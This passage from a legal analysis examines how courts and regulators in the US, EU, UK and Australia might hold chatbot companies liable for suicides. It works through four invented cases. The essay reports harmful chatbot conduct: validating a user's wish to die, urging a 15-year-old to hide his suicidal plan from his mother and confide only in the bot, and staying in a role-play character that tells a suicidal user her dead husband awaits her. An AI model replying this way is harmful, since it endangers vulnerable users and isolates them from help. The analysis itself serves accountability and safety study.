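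These laws are easier for a state to use than for a bereaved family, because the state doesn't have to prove that a reply caused a particular death. Florida can ask a court to order changes to the product and impose penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. But the penalties go to the state, and a company could comply with a ruling on deception by promising less without changing the chatbot.

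Florida's claim that ChatGPT offered dangerous instructions to children goes beyond advertising. OpenAI may answer that the state's deceptive practices act excludes claims for personal injury or death. Florida can reply that it is seeking penalties for OpenAI's business practices, not compensation for anyone's injury. This seems the better reading, though it would be harder to defend if Florida's evidence consisted mostly of injuries.

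State suits have another advantage now that Character Technologies is bankrupt. A bankruptcy filing automatically halts most private lawsuits against a company. A government can generally continue a suit to enforce its consumer protection laws, though it can't freely collect a money judgment.

### Product liability in the European Union

European Union legislation has settled part of what American judges are still debating. The new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly includes software and counts medically recognised damage to psychological health as an injury. Someone in the EU who developed psychosis after months of talking to a chatbot would not have to persuade a judge that a chatbot can be a product.

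Claimants can also prove their case more easily. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of injury the claimant suffered. Where technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or causation, the court can presume either one if the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions. If it controlled the updates, it generally can't escape liability by showing that the defect appeared after release.

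But the directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product, and the EU's highest court had already ruled similarly in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader had a toxic reaction. The court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. OpenAI could cite *Krone* in Europe much as it could cite the mushroom-guide case in California. A claimant would answer, as Megan Garcia did, that the defect was in the software that produced the advice.

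The date also limits the directive's effect. The 1985 rules still govern products placed on the market before then, so the directive will not help claims over deaths in 2025.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploit vulnerabilities such as age, to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban on manipulation applies even if distorting behaviour was only the effect and not the objective. Regulators enforce the Act, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

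A chatbot that talked a child out of telling his parents about a plan to die could fit this ban. The main difficulty is the word "purposefully", but the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 help a regulator by accepting that a system may learn manipulative techniques in training without its developer intending it. An isolated bad reply would still make a weak case, and the ban gives a family no direct claim for damages.

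### British crimes and Australian codes

In England and Wales, the Online Safety Act 2023 made it an offence to encourage or assist serious self-harm, with up to five years in prison. The older offence of encouraging or assisting suicide carries up to 14 years. Neither offence requires anyone to have been harmed, but both require a person who intended the encouragement. They could apply to someone who built a chatbot character to urge strangers to hurt themselves, but a company whose model produced the same words unprompted would be much harder to convict.

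Under the Online Safety Act's rules for services, by contrast, a company deciding whether a bot's output is illegal content must consider the state of mind of the person who may be assumed to control the bot. This identifies whose intent counts, but it doesn't help when that person lacked the required intent.

The Act also doesn't cover every chatbot. Ofcom, the regulator, explained in 2024 that the Act covers chatbots that users create and share with other users, as on Character.AI, and chatbots that search across websites. A chatbot that talks only to its own user and doesn't search across websites can fall outside the Act. In February 2026 the British government said it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbot providers.

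Australia's industry codes for companion chatbots, in force since 9 March 2026, do not depend on intent. Providers must keep children from sexual content and from content that promotes suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, using age checks where the risk requires them. The eSafety Commissioner, the national online safety regulator, can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million for breaches. It can act without waiting for a death or for a family to prove what caused one.

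### Does obeying the statute protect the company?

In California, a company that obeys these laws can still lose a negligence case. Both SB 243 and SB 1119 provide that their duties are "cumulative" and do not relieve a company of duties under other law. American courts generally treat compliance with a safety statute as evidence of reasonable care, but not conclusive evidence, because a statute usually sets a minimum. A jury could easily find a company careless if its chatbot shows a hotline number every time, as SB 243 requires, but goes on praising a plan to die.

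Complying with a statute will help a company more when the statute addressed the precise problem. If a family complains that two hours a day was too long for a sixteen-year-old, the company can reply that the legislature considered the matter and chose two hours.

Showing that a company violated one of these statutes helps a family's case but rarely decides it. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, a violation can create a presumption that the company was careless, and the doctrine fits these statutes better than many because they plainly aim to prevent suicide. The family must still connect the particular violation to the death. A company that fails to publish its protocol on its website violates SB 243, but it is hard to see how that failure would cause a death. Having no protocol at all is a serious violation, but the company can still argue that a referral to crisis services would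 have made no difference.

A family must show much the same thing to prove that a company failed to take "reasonable measures" against a listed output as it would in an ordinary negligence case, so the presumption helps the family little. The fixed limits in Adam's Law are more useful. If a company let a child chat for six hours a day without a parent's permission, the family could prove the violation from the logs and concentrate on causation.

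The five deaths in the original coordinated cases all happened before SB 243 took effect, so none of this applies to them and the families must rely on the older law.

Another California statute, AB 316, may affect more cases than any of the companion chatbot laws. Since January 2026, it has prevented anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a suit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute foreseeability and causation or blame others, including the user.

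## Four invented conversations judged from start to finish

Four invented people, Ruth, Martin, Ben and Clara, each talk to the same general-purpose chatbot in California in November 2026 and die by suicide within a day of their last message. The chatbot remembers earlier sessions, and the company's own tests have shown that dangerous replies become more common in long conversations. All four families sue for negligence and defective design.

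Ruth, 38, sends the chatbot a single message saying she has felt low since her divorce and asking whether there is anyone she could talk to at night. The chatbot replies kindly, suggests a friend or her doctor, and gives the number of a local helpline that closed in March.

Martin, 44, has lost his business and his marriage. He sends 2,000 messages in five weeks, and the chatbot refers him to a crisis line 60 times. In 11 other replies it tells him that wanting to die makes sense. The safety classifier flags 40 of his messages, but nobody at the company reads them.

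Ben is 15, and his account lists his age. Over two months the classifier flags 140 of his messages, 30 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, and nobody reads those either. One evening he writes that he is thinking of killing himself and wonders whether to tell his mother. A crisis line appears, but the chatbot's reply beneath it says that she would not understand and that he should confide only in the chatbot. His phone shows that he deleted a draft message to her a minute later.

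Clara, 26, asks for a story. She plays a widow who longs to join her dead husband, and the chatbot plays him. After three weeks she writes that she is no longer talking about the widow and that she intends to die that night. The chatbot answers as the husband, tells her he is waiting, and gives no crisis line.

The table gives tentative predictions of how a California court would see each case. They are tentative because the real cases are unresolved. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported on 1 December that the families are still waiting to learn whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible. Goldman warned after *Garcia* that early wins like that one may give plaintiffs "false hope".

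| | Ruth | Martin | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of reply | Wrong fact in a kind answer | Validation of a wish to die | Discourages a child from seeking help | Continues a story after a real disclosure |
| Foreseeability | Weak | Strong | Strong | Weak before the disclosure, strong after |
| Notice | None about her or the number | General; specific notice doubtful | General; good argument for specific | General; specific notice doubtful |
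| Available safeguard | A number that staff check | Crisis protocol; review of whole conversations | The same, plus an alert to a parent | Leaving the story |
| Causation | Very weak | Doubtful | Fairly strong | Doubtful |
| Speech defence | Hardly needed | Respectable | Weak | Strong before the disclosure, weaker after |
| SB 243 | Referral duty probably does not apply | Company gave referrals; protocol open to attack | Company gave a referral; nothing on secrecy | Probable breach |
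| Favours | Company | Family, narrowly | Family | Family, on the last reply only |
| Confidence | High | Low | Fairly high | Moderate |

### Ruth and the closed helpline

Ruth's chatbot made an ordinary error. Apart from the number, its advice was sound and much like what other chatbots give. Fortune reports that when the three chatbots in the RAND study declined to answer a question about suicide, they generally told people to turn to a friend, a professional or a hotline.

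Her family's best argument is that the company could easily have avoided the mistake by displaying 988, the national crisis line, from a list that an employee checks, instead of letting the model produce a number from its training data. A jury might call that careless, but the family would still have to show that the carelessness caused her death. If Ruth's phone records show no call to the dead number, the claim fails. If she did call, the family must show that a counsellor would probably have kept her alive, and they have little evidence of that because she never mentioned suicide.

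For the same reason, California's SB 243 probably doesn't help Ruth's family. It requires a referral when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, and Ruth wrote only that she felt low. If she had mentioned suicide, her family could argue that giving her a number nobody answers is not a referral to a crisis service.

### Martin's sixty referrals

Martin's case could go either way. In most of the eleven replies, the chatbot agreed that he had nothing left and asked him to say more. This acknowledged his pain but also supported his conclusion. Some replies alleged in real suits are harder to interpret. According to Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), GPT-4o titled its chats with Alice Carrier about attempting suicide "Trying Again Together", and its last words to her were "I'm with you." The title is damning if the transcripts confirm it. The last words could comfort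 someone who had decided to live, so their meaning depends on what she had just written.

The company can't plausibly say that it didn't expect replies like those Martin received, since its own tests had found them. Causation is harder to prove. Martin was an adult with two heavy losses, and he might have died anyway. If he cancelled a doctor's appointment the morning after one of the eleven replies, his family would have definite evidence to show a jury. Without such evidence, the experts will probably disagree and the jury will have to choose between them.

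The company also has a respectable free-speech argument, because people have long debated whether a ruined man has reason to live. But Martin's disclosures weaken the company's argument.

Martin's family would gain little by using a criminal statute to add claims of manslaughter or deliberate encouragement of suicide. Both are among the claims in the suits that Tech Justice Law filed in October, according to *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (Gibson, 2026). In Martin's case, nothing suggests that anyone at the company wanted him to die, and the 60 referrals suggest the opposite.

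### Ben's deleted message

Ben's family has the best claim. The company had his age, his message was clear, and the reply steered him away from the person most likely to help. The deleted draft is evidence of causation that most families lack. The free-speech defence is weak because a remark about Ben's mother expresses no idea of value to anyone else.

SB 243 does little for Ben, because the chatbot displayed a crisis line and the act doesn't address secrecy. The act requires companies to state that companion chatbots may not suit some minors, but his mother would not have learned from that warning what to look for. If the conversation had taken place after July 2027, Adam's Law would have required reasonable measures against this kind of reply.

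The remaining doubts are mostly about the law. An appeals court could hold that a chatbot is not a product, which would leave the negligence claim standing. It could also protect more of the chatbot's output than the *Garcia* court was willing to, and that might defeat the negligence claim as well.

### Clara's story

For three weeks, the company behind Clara's chatbot could be blamed for little, because fiction about grief and death is lawful and common. After her last message, a careful company's chatbot should have left the story and answered her directly.

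One plain question might have been enough at first. Edelson PC's *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to "assume best intentions" and forbade it to ask users what they meant. If Clara's company had a similar rule, it gave up one of its easiest precautions.

The company will say that Clara hid her intentions behind a story. OpenAI's lawyers similarly argue that Adam Raine repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past ChatGPT's warnings, according to The Decoder. This is a good response to a complaint about the three weeks of fiction, though the states suing OpenAI object that some of its safeguards are too easy to get round, as Bernard and Hendrix report. But it doesn't answer a complaint about the last reply, because Clara had stopped hiding her intentions by then.

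Clara's family should not copy the deception claim in Megan Garcia's suit. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let that claim proceed partly because Garcia alleged that Sewell was too young to understand that the Daenerys character was not real. Clara was an adult who had asked for a story and written half of it.

SB 243 is more useful to Clara's family. It exempts a chatbot in a video game only if the chatbot sticks to the game and cannot discuss subjects such as self-harm, so the company couldn't avoid the law by calling its product a game. Clara wrote that she meant to die and received no referral. The company can still argue that it had a protocol, which failed once. It can also argue that she had made up her mind before the last reply, so causation remains doubtful.

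### Changing one fact

Most single changes move Martin's case and leave Ruth's and Ben's where they were.

**Age.** If Martin were 15 and the company knew it, his family would have a clear advantage. A jury would assign him less fault, and the company would struggle to defend eleven such replies to a child as opinions about life. If Ben were 35 and wondering whether to tell his wife, his family would probably still win, but with a smaller award. Ruth's case would be the same at any age.

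Without the 140 flags, Ben's family could not argue that the company knew about him in particular. They would keep the design claim and could still argue that a careful company would have tested how its chatbot answers suicidal children. If Martin had 400 flags, with more each week, the company could no longer blame false alarms for its failure to look. A single flag on Ruth's message would change nothing, because it would call for little more than a helpline number, which the company tried to give.

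**A safeguard left switched off**

Suppose the company had built a system that passes suicidal conversations to a more careful model, had found that it prevented 90 percent of dangerous replies, and had left it off because it shortened conversations. Martin's family could then prove fault easily and might seek punitive damages. The Raines allege something similar. Edelson PC says that ChatGPT would refuse requests for copyrighted text and end the conversation, but that OpenAI chose not to have it do the same when users discussed suicide. The comparison shows that OpenAI could stop a conversation, though despair is harder to recognise than a request for a whole book.

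Even then, the families would have to prove that the safeguard would have saved someone. Suppose there was a 90 percent chance that it would have prevented Ben's reply, a 70 percent chance that he would then have told his mother, and an 80 percent chance that she could have kept him safe. Multiplying the three gives 50.4 percent, barely more likely than not, although each step was likely. If the jury raises the chance that he would have told his mother to 90 percent because of the deleted draft, the result is about 65 percent. But if the safeguard prevented only 60 percent of such replies, the result would be 43 percent even with that higher figure, and on these figures the family would lose. A defence expert may well show the jury this arithmetic.

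**A parent's warning.** Suppose Ben's mother had emailed the company a week earlier with screenshots, and an employee had read the email and sent her a link to a help page. The company would have had specific notice and could have acted on just his account. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep one man's account suspended after his former girlfriend said he was a danger to her, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). That order was temporary and concerned danger to someone else, but it shows that a court will consider suspending a user's account.

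The email would also give the company an argument on causation. If Ben's mother already knew that he was suicidal, the reply concealed less from her, and a jury might assign her part of the fault. On balance, the warning would help the family's case, because she had asked for help and received a link.

The same warning would help Clara's family more. If her mother had written to the company that the widow's longing was Clara's own, the company could no longer treat three weeks of replies as fiction, and the family could complain about all of them. Only a warning that the number no longer worked would help Ruth's family, and they would still have to prove causation.

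### Three mistakes of judgment

The first mistake is to quote one reply out of context. Suppose the chatbot had told Martin that wanting to die made sense after such a year, and had then asked who could sit with him that night. A lawyer who quoted only the first half would make a good reply look like one of the eleven. The Raines quote ChatGPT as writing, "[t]hat mindset makes sense in its own dark way." By their own account, Adam had written that life was meaningless, not that he wanted to die, but the reply sounds like approval of suicide when quoted alone. A jury should judge it by what Adam had written up to then. Other replies in their complaint are much worse.

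Counting words is a similar mistake. Mathias Habib's father told KQED that "eudaimonia", a Greek term for a life well lived, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. The count shows that the subject kept coming up, but not who raised it or what ChatGPT wrote about it.

The second is to treat a referral as a complete defence. The chatbot gave Martin 60 referrals, which are real evidence of care, but they became rare when he needed them most. It gave 52 of them in the first two weeks, when he sent 400 messages, or about one for every eight messages. It gave the other eight in the last three weeks, when he sent 1,600, or one for every 200. All eleven bad replies came in those last three weeks.

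A referral can also fail even when the user follows it. According to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), OpenAI said in its answer to the Raines that Adam had told ChatGPT he repeatedly reached out to people, including ones he trusted. If that is true, Adam did not simply ignore advice to seek help, and ChatGPT's replies after those attempts failed matter more than how often it had told him to try.

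The third is to infer from a death that the company should have foreseen it. All four of the invented users died, so the deaths can't explain why Ben's family has a good case and Ruth's doesn't. Tech Justice Law Project calls the death of Joshua Enneking a foreseeable consequence "of deploying inadequately tested AI products at scale." Proof from his family that the testing was inadequate would support the claim, but his death alone does not.

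A jury can guard against this by imagining everyone who might have sent the same message. Suppose that 2 of every 100,000 people who write what Ruth wrote die within a week, compared with 1,000 of every 100,000 who write what Clara wrote at the end. A careful company would treat Clara's message as an emergency, even though 99 percent of the people who send it survive the week. Ruth died, but the company would have had no reason to treat her message that way.
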